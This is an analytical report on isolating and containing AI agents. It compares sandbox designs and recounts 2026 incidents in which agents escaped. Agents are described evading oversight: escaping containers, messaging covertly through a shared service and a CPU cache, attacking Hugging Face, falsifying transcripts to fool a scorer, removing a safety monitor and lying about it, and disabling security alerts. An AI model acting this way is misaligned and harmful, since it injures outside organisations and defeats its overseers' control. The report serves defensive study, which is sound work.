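*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) adds a layer between an agent and its host that lets the agent write new tools for itself without gaining new rights. An action goes ahead only if the agent has an access capability for it, the current task permits it, a fixed policy or a person approves it, and the budget covers it. A person's approval can't make up for a missing access capability. A separate check decides whether the data may go to its destination.

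Zhang reports that the agent completed all 33 test tasks, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals in the 119 cases testing for each. If those cases were a random sample, the true rate of unauthorised effects could still be about 2.5 per cent. The tests are the developer's own, so they are probably even weaker evidence of how well the layer would resist a determined attacker. The layer's security also depends on the host's operating system and the Python interpreter, and Zhang doesn't claim that the layer isolates an agent as a kernel would.

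*Airlock*, which puts the agent and its supervisor in separate virtual machines, comes closest to a working version of Guillotine. Both machines run in trusted execution environments, so the design also protects the supervisor from a hostile host. The agent's machine can share memory only with the supervisor's. The trusted base includes the processor, its firmware and the supervisor's whole Linux kernel, which is far larger than anything Mickens and colleagues intended. The two machines can also share processor hardware, so some side channels that Guillotine would remove remain.

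The supervisor sends its log to an append-only ledger on another company's servers. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger has recorded it. If an attacker later takes over the supervisor too, the earlier records survive, except those of activity other than new connections in the last few seconds before the takeover.

In tests with 12 kinds of task, the average time per task rose 7 per cent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The agent's local work slowed by 33 per cent, but most of the time was spent waiting for the model. The ledger added another 3.6 seconds. The designers had to use an emulator and a small development board because no commercial processor had the Arm features they needed. They argue step by step that the design is secure, but report no attempt to break it.

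| Design | Threat addressed | Trusted base | Cost | State of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillotine, by Mickens and colleagues | A deployed model that tries to escape or improve itself | Special chips, hypervisor, misbehaviour detector, physical switches; administrators in part | New processors; every device request relayed | Proposal; not built |
| AgenticOS, by Zhao and colleagues | A hijacked agent that combines permitted actions | Minimal kernel, policy layer, builder, gateway, authors of manifests | Existing software must change; slower requests | Proposal; not built |
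| AgentKernel, by Zou and colleagues | Hostile text, false identities, poisoned memory, misuse of tools | The added layer and the ordinary kernel | Not measured | Architecture and security analysis |
| Agent libOS, by Zhang | An agent that gains rights by changing its own tools | The added layer, Python, the host's operating system, human approvers | Tools must go through the added layer | Built; developer's own tests |
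| *Airlock* | An agent that controls its own kernel, and a hostile host | Processor, firmware, the supervisor's virtual machine | 7 per cent more time per task, or about 11 with the ledger | Prototype; speed measured on substitute hardware; no reported attacks |
| Four existing agents, tested by Pirch and colleagues | Malicious extensions and users | Mostly the agent's own program; a container around NemoClaw | Not measured | In use; each failed at least 7 of 16 attacks |

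## How did isolation fail at AI companies in 2026, and what did they change?

Most of these designs were still only proposals in 2026, while AI companies were running many thousands of agents behind ordinary containers, virtual machines and network rules. That year, several companies disclosed that agents had got past such barriers in training or in tests. In the best documented case, agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into another company in July.

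### OpenAI's sandboxes before July

OpenAI ran the commands of each training or test run in separate containers. It controlled network access separately, according to its August 2026 technical report on the incident. Some tasks had filtered access to websites, and others had no internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI connected the containers to Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet for the agents, many of which shared one credential for it.

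Artifactory was a complicated program with its own internet access, and agents that should have been isolated from one another all used it. Permission to contact it was therefore less narrow than it looks, though it seems as sensible as letting an agent contact only two Python hosts.

### Warnings from May to July

On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, a package service, and failed, but it left a file there. Four days later, another agent with a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found notes like this one and left their own.

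By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the next incident didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

That incident began on 26 June, when agents in a cybersecurity test exploited another flaw and became administrators of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. Investigators found the takeover only after this outage, eight days after the first alert.

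The responders took the service offline, removed the shared credential, blocked the functions the agents had exploited and rebuilt the rest. They also told JFrog about the flaw. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) that night. The responders had fixed one flaw in Artifactory but kept the connection to it, and the agents found another flaw.

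Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That is fair, though OpenAI did act on the takeover once it understood what had happened. But OpenAI treated it as a fault in a product, when the larger problem was that agents in training had learned to look for such faults.

### The attack on Hugging Face

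OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit security flaws. An agent passes by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into the target. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The research model drove most of the attack.

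METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the agents with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had joined a new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

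Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Within hours, the agents found a way to work out the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had got each flag. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

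OpenAI's scorer had no such check. The agents could have passed by handing in the flags, so the attack gained them nothing. In the Super Mario example of 2016, the operator could remove the motive for an escape by scoring on a separate machine. OpenAI's agents acted on a wrong guess about the scorer, which suggests that removing the reward for an escape may not be enough if the agent doesn't know the reward is gone.

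On 9 July, two agents separately got out of their containers and took full control of the virtual machines they were running in. One then tried to contact the internet. OpenAI's network controls, which ran outside the virtual machine, blocked the attempt, so the agent got around them through Artifactory, a service it was permitted to use.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them on the message board. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's data-processing software to obtain credentials for its internal systems. Those credentials were on the board 26 minutes later. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that the intruder reached some internal datasets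 and several credentials, but reports no sign of tampering with the models and datasets that the public can download.

Some of the agents recognised in their written reasoning that they had no permission to attack a real company. One paused for this reason, but another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

### Detection and shutdown

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the combination of several alerts revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.

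Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's network. Between 13 and 19 July, they worked their way to full control of a research cluster that ran sandboxes. They also obtained access tokens linked to OpenAI's store of secrets and its cloud accounts. These tokens might help an intruder get from a sandbox's host to a model's host. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

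On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 package repositories that had served as the message board. Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that everything running on the research model's family had stopped, but on 29 July they found one more version still in use. Shutting down inference stops an escaped agent's planning only if the operator knows everywhere the model is running.

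The agents also looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, because they believed the scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, where the command shown differed from the one that had run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors see. These statements may both be true if the monitors read a separate record.

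For its investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face then closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes, even at weekends.

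### OpenAI's first repairs

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym test, required everything in the research environment to run in a microVM, and cut off outgoing network traffic. It later removed Artifactory from that environment. OpenAI said in an 18 August post that it had also paused its most capable models wherever they could run code or use internet tools. It soon restored a more limited way of running code and then reviewed each kind of work separately. It said the measures had caused great cost and delay.

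Under the longer plan in the technical report, OpenAI would put two independent layers of network control around risky code, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster, so that the code would stay contained if either layer failed. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time. JFrog fixed Artifactory, and Willison (2026), a software developer who followed the case, counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the release notes.

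OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write as they work. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the work. OpenAI says that if this system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI was checking a known case with monitors it had improved with this behaviour in mind. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had let the test continue after receiving an alert on 27 June.

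OpenAI also tested the effect of the safeguards it had switched off. It found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. This supports OpenAI's claim that its public products were safer than its test environment. It also means the test environment needed stronger isolation than the products did, because it had fewer other safeguards.

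In a separate post on long-running models, OpenAI describes rerunning a small set of internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be minor. In one of them, without a good reason, the model explored other live machines under its user's account and tried unsuccessfully to get into other employees' machines. "Minor" may be too generous, because the July attack also grew out of agents looking around for something useful.

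### The failure of 20 September

The next published failure came during a training run that was meant to have no internet access. The agent had to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues, using an offline search tool. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the agent ran out of useful searches and began to test its network restrictions. A web proxy blocked its attempt to contact a public chatbot, but it then reached the chatbot through the system that looks up network names, which OpenAI had misconfigured. The agent sent a trial question about France, then 18 requests for help with its task.

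Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the response times. The monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours. An automatic stop failed to end it, so staff stopped it by hand. Under the rule OpenAI had described in August, they should have paused the run about two hours earlier.

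The agent apparently did no harm in that time. But in July, stolen credentials got from Hugging Face's servers to the agents' message board in 26 minutes, so a delay of two and a half hours could matter a great deal if an agent were attacking something.

OpenAI's safety case, the written argument that the run was safe enough to go ahead, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false, and the second held for this run but not in general. OpenAI found other cases in which agents had got out by the same route, and its monitors had not graded all of them as severe. In some, the monitors had treated an agent's failure to find the information it wanted as a sign that it hadn't got out, although its requests had reached outside services.

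Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI's upgrades after July had proved insufficient. OpenAI then added two independent controls, either of which would have blocked this route, and also limited name lookups to a short list of domains. It had already promised two independent layers in August, so at least one of them probably didn't cover name lookups.

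The company stopped the affected run on 20 September and then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It decided not to train the model involved any further and planned to start a new run instead.

### Cases in other tests and at other companies

After July, OpenAI began searching its records for earlier misbehaviour. In one case, on 18 June, an agent looking for information on public spending on medicines got into an Australian government health portal and opened some private files. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and told the Australian government on 10 September. The Australian authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data.

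In other cases, agents used passwords that people had accidentally exposed, or got around paywalls. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI had said in August that the July events did not affect customer data, so these leaks either happened on other occasions or came to light later.

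Outside testers had problems with the same models. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol a simulated network to attack, along with live internet access to make the test realistic. According to OpenAI, the institute meant the agents to attack only the simulated network, and its instructions listed several systems as off limits but didn't cover how the agents could use the internet. While looking for a way into the simulated network, the model took two actions that the institute had not authorised. No technical control kept the agents off the rest of the internet, so containment depended entirely on the instructions.

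The misconfigured tests that let Anthropic's models onto the internet also ran in an outside party's environment. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* refers to a series of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and other rivals about models that attacked outside systems or took other unsanctioned actions on them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* lists Google among the companies with reports of misbehaving AI.

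A misconfigured environment can be more dangerous than an open one. A model instructed to attack everything within reach, on the assumption that it is all simulated, may attack a real company by following those instructions.

### Training without the live internet

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, 11 days after the September failure. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the company's 23 October statement announcing its new arrangements. Its most capable models now train without live internet access in an "offline world", a saved and indexed copy of part of the web where they can still learn to search, browse and use applications. An agent can communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised it to contact.

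Agents can't attack a saved web page or use it to send messages to the outside world. But if many agents share a copy that keeps any trace of what they do there, as Artifactory did, it could still work as a storage channel. OpenAI therefore has to isolate the agents from one another as well as from the internet.

Several barriers surround the offline environment, so that an agent that gets past one should meet another. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* lists restricted containers, virtual machines, network controls and monitoring.

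OpenAI tested the barriers by having its most capable cybersecurity models attack them. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, the test used hundreds of billions of tokens. The agents found three kinds of weakness.

- They escaped from microVMs by combining several flaws. OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, the open-source project behind Docker.
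- They communicated between separate virtual machines through the timing of a shared processor cache. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache* explains that OpenAI had asked them to exchange test secrets without a network connection, and they did.
- They found flaws in almost every service that the sandboxes could still contact. OpenAI had kept a few connections for logging, measurements and authentication, and the flaws gave the agents limited forms of internet access.

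The second result confirms experimentally that agents can use the covert channels described earlier, although OpenAI hasn't reported any agent doing so outside a test. OpenAI responded by adding checks to its monitoring. This needs less hardware than giving each guest its own processor cores, but it detects the channel without closing it.

The third result is more troubling because it involves the connections left after OpenAI had spent weeks removing others. OpenAI applied patches, tightened the network rules and reported the flaws to the services' makers. It says complete isolation isn't feasible yet because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

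OpenAI concluded that the attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity" from the monitors. This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI says that its monitors currently catch every attempt to get past its security, but that more capable models may find unknown weaknesses. OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous attack tests and made large tests of this kind part of the safety case for training and evaluation.

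Anthropic made a similar change about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, when it began to limit its newest models' access to the live internet, according to The Vanguard USA. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic has disabled live web access for its internal evaluations.

### An agent that removed its monitor

OpenAI's argument depends heavily on monitoring. According to The Vanguard USA, which cites The Verge, an agent based on GPT-6 Astra removed a safety monitor during ordinary coding work inside OpenAI and then lied about it. The news came out two days before OpenAI's announcement.

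This was a failure of integrity, and stronger isolation might not have helped, because a coding agent has permission to change code. The remedy is to run the monitor where the agent has no write access, as *Airlock* does, or to require a person to approve any change to the monitor. This is easy for an agent in a sandbox but harder for one whose job is to maintain the company's own safety software.

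### What outsiders have verified

Outsiders have confirmed much more about the July attack than about the repairs. Hugging Face independently found the stolen credentials and the same outside account that OpenAI had identified. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's main findings, but it did so as a paid adviser to OpenAI's lawyers.

METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, so many that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, but METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR's remit did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster or the planned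 repairs. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that independent investigators should also examine whether a company's planned repairs would address the root causes.

Some evidence on the repairs came on 23 October, when METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to UA.News. So outsiders have tested the systems to some extent and found vulnerabilities that OpenAI's own tests had not. Anyone can also inspect the patches to Linux, gVisor and the other open-source projects. The date when training resumed, the times for September and the claim that monitors catch every attempt all come from OpenAI.

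### Sorting the failures

The table covers the cases for which companies or investigators have given at least some explanation.

| Case | What should have prevented it | What failed | Detection and response | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training runs in May | No internet; no contact between agents | A shared service that agents had permission to use; response | A team noticed in late May; nobody closed the route | Unauthorised internet access |
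| OpenAI, cybersecurity test from 26 June | The same | The same service; response | Alert after a day; service offline eight days later | An internal service taken over, then an outage |
| OpenAI, Australian portal, 18 June | The portal's own access controls | Not explained | 54 days to discover | Some private files opened |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face, July | No internet; no contact between agents | Container boundary; the shared service again; response | OpenAI's alert after 11 days | Servers, credentials and private code at Hugging Face; a cluster at OpenAI |
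| UK AI Security Institute, test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions to attack only a simulated network | Instructions unclear about the internet | Not given | Two unauthorised actions |
| Anthropic, outside tests | No internet | A third party's misconfiguration | Not given | Unauthorised internet access |
| OpenAI, training run on 20 September | No internet | Misconfigured name lookups; automatic stop; response | Alert after 15 minutes; stopped about two and a half hours later | 19 messages to an outside chatbot |
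| OpenAI, coding work, reported in October | A safety monitor | The agent could remove the monitor | Not given | A monitor removed and a false report |

Only one of these incidents, the July attack, involved flaws in the isolating software itself, and the network controls still stopped that agent from connecting directly to the internet. A permitted connection to a shared service contributed to three incidents, and misconfiguration contributed to two. Response was slow in every OpenAI case with published times, ranging from two and a half hours in September to nearly eight weeks for the Australian portal.

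These numbers are too small and too selective to show how often each kind of failure happens. OpenAI accounts for most of the table partly because it has published more than its competitors. It also had less choice about disclosing the July attack, since Hugging Face had already made it public and reported it to the police. When an escape harms nobody outside the company, there is no outside victim to report it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that some disclosures will depend on other companies, because they involve flaws in those companies' systems. The table also omits any failures that monitoring missed.

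Agents can defeat a sandbox without breaking its kernel or hypervisor, so an operator who only replaces containers with microVMs would leave open the main escape routes of 2026. The isolating software was not necessarily strong, since agents had little need to attack it while an easier way out existed. When OpenAI closed the easier routes and told its agents to look for others, they found ways out of the microVMs too.

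## Can isolation hold against an AI that finds flaws faster than its defenders?

In autumn 2026, OpenAI told its agents to look for ways out of their microVMs, and the agents found some. Operators can fix the flaws that such tests reveal, but a more capable system may find others. A few computer scientists have argued that fixing flaws would never be enough, because containing a superintelligence (an AI far more intelligent than any person) is mathematically impossible.

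### The computability argument

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) bases its argument on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop or run forever.

1. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this question correctly for every program and every input. If somebody wrote such a checker, somebody else could write a program that asks the checker about itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.
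2. Now suppose there is a program called Harm, which always decides correctly, in a finite time, whether running a program R on an input D will harm people.
3. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then does something harmful. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that T runs cut off from the outside world, so the first part can't hurt anybody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops, and only then.
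4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. The answer reveals whether T stops. This would work for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so Harm can't exist.
5. Assume that a superintelligence can run any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one harmful action available. No general method can then decide whether it will do harm.
6. Call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would do harm, and otherwise lets it act. Such a strategy would have to include Harm, so nobody can write it.

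Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people have made progress on other unsolvable problems by accepting approximate answers. At best, they say, operators would have to accept a small error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. To show how hard prediction can be in practice, they describe a machine with five internal states, vastly simpler than an AI system, that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

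### Predicting a program and limiting it

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) within weeks. It mainly argues that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER adds that developers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

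That suggestion suits a model host, where engineers write the inference program and can keep it fixed, but not the tool sandbox of a coding agent, which writes and runs new programs. Alfonseca and colleagues' fifth step describes such an agent fairly well, so an operator can't expect to vet all the agent's code by predicting what it will do.

A different reply is that a sandbox only has to limit which bits leave the machine, not predict what a program will do. Suppose an agent writes a program that looks for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture and, if it finds one, sends the user's files to a stranger. Nobody can say whether the program will ever find one. But if the sandbox has no network connection and doesn't contain the files, the program can't send them even if it does.

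The proof relies on this kind of isolation, because its third step assumes that T can run without affecting the outside world. The disagreement is partly about what "containment" means. Alfonseca and colleagues don't count a box that blocks all output, since it would also block harmless actions, but such a box does qualify if containment means keeping a system's effects within limits its operators set.

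The theorem applies again when useful output leaves the sandbox. If an agent writes a network driver and the company installs it on its servers, somebody has to judge whether the driver is harmful. Limiting the driver's size and where the agent can send it wouldn't help much. A reviewer can prove some narrow properties of the driver, such as which memory it touches, but has no method that will always detect harm. The theorem therefore rules out perfect screening of a capable system's output. It doesn't settle whether a host can keep everything else in, which depends on whether the host's software works as intended.

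### Flaws that AI has found in isolating software

According to the French technology site Clubic, OpenAI gave its attacking agents the source code of its infrastructure. One of the flaws the agents used to escape a microVM was in Kata Containers, and a fix is now available.

In its statement of 23 October, which ETV Bharat reproduces, OpenAI mentions unknown flaws and escapes from virtual machines but doesn't give their number, their severity or how often the attacks succeeded. OpenAI says it has reported and fixed many of the virtual-machine flaws, but doesn't say how many remain. The best outside evidence is the public fixes, since other people can check whether the code was wrong. The fixes show that AI agents can now find real flaws in isolating software, but not whether they find them faster than people repair them.

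OpenAI's test was demanding because the agents had the source code, though a contained model may have much of the same knowledge, since Linux, gVisor and Kata Containers are open source. The test's weakness was that OpenAI relied on its models to report what they found. A model could leave a flaw out of its report to keep an escape route for later. There is no sign that any did, but a list of reported flaws can't rule this out.

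Defenders can also use AI to find flaws. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, and considers this crucial because protection would then improve as models become more capable. An attacker still has the advantage of needing only one way out that the defender hasn't closed. But an escape that combines several flaws fails if the defender repairs any one of them. Defenders can also test their systems before an attacker does. Clubic reports that OpenAI now requires a simulated attack before each training run of its most advanced models. If the attack reveals a weak service, engineers can remove it altogether, which an attacker can't prevent.

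Much of this advantage disappears if operators are slow to install fixes. Somebody has to write, test and publish each fix, and every operator then has to install it. Publishing a fix can increase the risk until operators install it, because anyone, including an AI, can compare the old and new versions to see where the flaw was.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the developers of a host's software release a patch for one serious flaw each month and the operator takes 12 days to install it. The host then has a publicly known flaw 40 per cent of the time. Cutting the delay to three days reduces this to 10 per cent. A new microVM can start with a patched guest kernel, but updating the host's kernel usually means restarting the machine and interrupting everything on it. When OpenAI's own agents suggest a patch, OpenAI can install it before anyone else sees it. Other companies have to wait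 for the release, so the discovery may briefly expose them.

### What more layers achieve

Babcock and colleagues recommended using several barriers because any one may have an unknown flaw. The benefit depends on whether the barriers fail for separate reasons. The figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose a sandbox has three layers, and an attempt to escape has one chance in a hundred of getting through each. If the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through all three is

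0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose there is also one chance in a thousand that an attempt finds a shared flaw that opens all three layers at once. The total chance is then about 0.001001, nearly all of it from the shared flaw. Over n independent attempts, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance for one attempt.

| Invented arrangement | Chance of escape in one attempt | Chance of at least one escape in 1,000 attempts |
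|---|---|---|
| Three layers, no shared flaw | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Four layers, no shared flaw | 1 in 100,000,000 | 0.001% |
| Three layers, shared flaw found 1 time in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| Four layers, shared flaw found 1 time in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| Three layers, shared flaw found 1 time in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | About 10% |

Adding a fourth layer makes almost no difference if the flaw shared by the first three also defeats it, while making that flaw ten times harder to find helps far more.

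Shared flaws are common in practice. The same Linux kernel enforces seccomp filters, Landlock rules and containers, so one kernel flaw may defeat all three layers. An administrator's password may also open every layer, and so may a service that all the sandboxes are allowed to contact, as Artifactory was at OpenAI. An operator who wants layers to fail separately could put a network filter on a different machine, with different software and different administrators.

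The attempts aren't independent either. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the software contains a shared flaw that every agent can find. Ignoring the tiny risk from separate failures, the chance of any escape in a thousand attempts is 0.1 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the attempts were independent. But if the flaw is present, all thousand attempts succeed. The average number of escapes is one in both cases, although a thousand escapes on the same day would be much harder to deal with than one. In July 2026 about 700 agents took part in the same attack, which resembles the shared-flaw case more than the independent one.

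Agents can also learn from one another. OpenAI's agents left notes that others read, so later attempts started with the results of earlier ones. Training can have the same effect if it rewards successful attempts. Operators learn as well, and agents should no longer be able to exploit a flaw once operators notice and repair it. But a new model may find a flaw that its predecessor repeatedly missed. A long record without escapes is therefore good evidence about the same model in the same sandbox, but much weaker evidence about the next model.

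### Output, operators and convenient permissions

Even a flawless host has to let some output through, and people act on that output. An AI that can't break the kernel may be able to persuade its operator to connect it to the internet. Babcock and colleagues suggested that nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted AGI above some level of intelligence, and that people should treat even its log files and performance figures with great care above a still higher level. They didn't say how to recognise either level. Alfonseca and colleagues add that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent, for the same reason that none can decide whether it is harmful.

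Some people who work on the newest models share the concern about persuasion. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, relaying an Axios report, quotes an unnamed researcher who expects that models smarter than people could "trick us successfully", and that many existing safety schemes would then stop working. This is one person's forecast, and the article doesn't name the researcher's employer. But any barrier that a person can switch off depends on that person's judgement, which an AI could manipulate.

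To make manipulation harder, Bostrom suggested that developers build several slightly different question-answering AIs and show people an answer only if all of them agree. The calculation about layers applies here too, because if the AIs learned the same hidden aim from the same training, they might all give the same misleading answer.

An AI often doesn't need to persuade people to grant it permissions, because they do so to save time. SideKernel, the microVM sandbox for Apple computers, lets an agent ask for a file outside the shared folder while it works. The user must approve each request in a window on the host, which is safer than sharing the whole disk. But the agent chooses what to ask for and when, and a user who has approved twenty sensible requests may not read the next one carefully. Some people in Prasakis's survey said they wanted sandboxes to be nearly invisible, which frequent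 requests would make impossible.

Permissions can also be vague in ways that a kernel cannot resolve. Besides the coding agent that removed its monitor, Clubic describes a second agent at OpenAI, based on GPT-6.1 Sol, that switched off alerts to the security team in early October. According to OpenAI, both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken them.

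Companies may leave safeguards out altogether. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". They have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so they may know more than most outsiders, but they don't say in the quote how often this happens or at which companies.

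### How much containment will developers accept?

Babcock and colleagues grade containment measures from light to heavy, which makes this a question of how much performance or ease of development to give up. One light measure is to put the computer's off switch where people can reach it. Medium measures noticeably reduce an AI's performance or make it harder to develop. Heavy measures include limiting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers.

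In 2016, most containment proposals offered theoretical guarantees against particular weaknesses, but Babcock and colleagues thought them too burdensome for competing companies. They knew of no research on which less burdensome measures gave the most protection. They argued that such research was worth doing, because a moderate measure may prevent more harm than a perfect one that people won't use.

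Prasakis' survey suggests that it has been hard to get people to adopt even light isolation measures. Of the 68 coding-agent users who answered, 26 currently ran their agents in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so and 35 had never tried.

| Reason for never using a sandbox | People, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Didn't know of any good options | 11 |
| The benefit didn't seem worth the effort | 9 |
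| The agent's built-in sandboxing was enough | 7 |
| It seemed too difficult | 4 |

Six of the seven former users said the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Current and former users complained most about setting up their tools again, getting network connections to work, and sharing files. These problems follow from isolation itself, since a sandbox separates a program from the user's tools, network and files. Sandbox developers can reduce the effort, as Prasakis did, but some of his solutions let more through the sandbox.

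Prasakis recruited people for his informal survey through his own contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and his university. A third of those who used agents worked in cybersecurity, so he thinks sandboxes are probably much less common among users in general. But the seven people who relied on their agent's built-in sandbox may have had some isolation. Counting them as sandbox users raises the share from 38 to 49 per cent.

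AI companies have stronger reasons to accept a burden, but they also have a lot to lose. In September, an OpenAI security engineer complained in an anonymous post that people kept telling him to just disconnect the models. He replied that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Each change could add a connection that the security team didn't plan for.

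Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to move inside them, in places such as Iowa. He also doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. The internet would still be exposed to agents run by the company's competitors.

Adler's objection applies more strongly to an air gap around the whole data centre, including the model host, than to isolating the models' tool sandboxes. Under OpenAI's new arrangement, researchers still control experiments remotely, while the models work with saved web pages. This is probably what Babcock and colleagues call medium containment. It protects outsiders from the models' commands, but it does less to protect the weights from a thief who takes over a researcher's account, because that account can still connect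 to the data centre. An air gap would protect the weights better, but it would have the drawback Adler describes.

### Main barrier, delay or supplement

One argument for making isolation the main barrier is that it doesn't depend on knowing a model's goals. OpenAI justified training without the internet by citing the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. If none of these is good enough, it makes sense to remove the connection. Removing it works well for training and tests, where a copy of the web can replace the real one. It works much less well for a product whose customers want it to send messages, buy things or manage their servers, because each of these uses requires an opening in the barrier.

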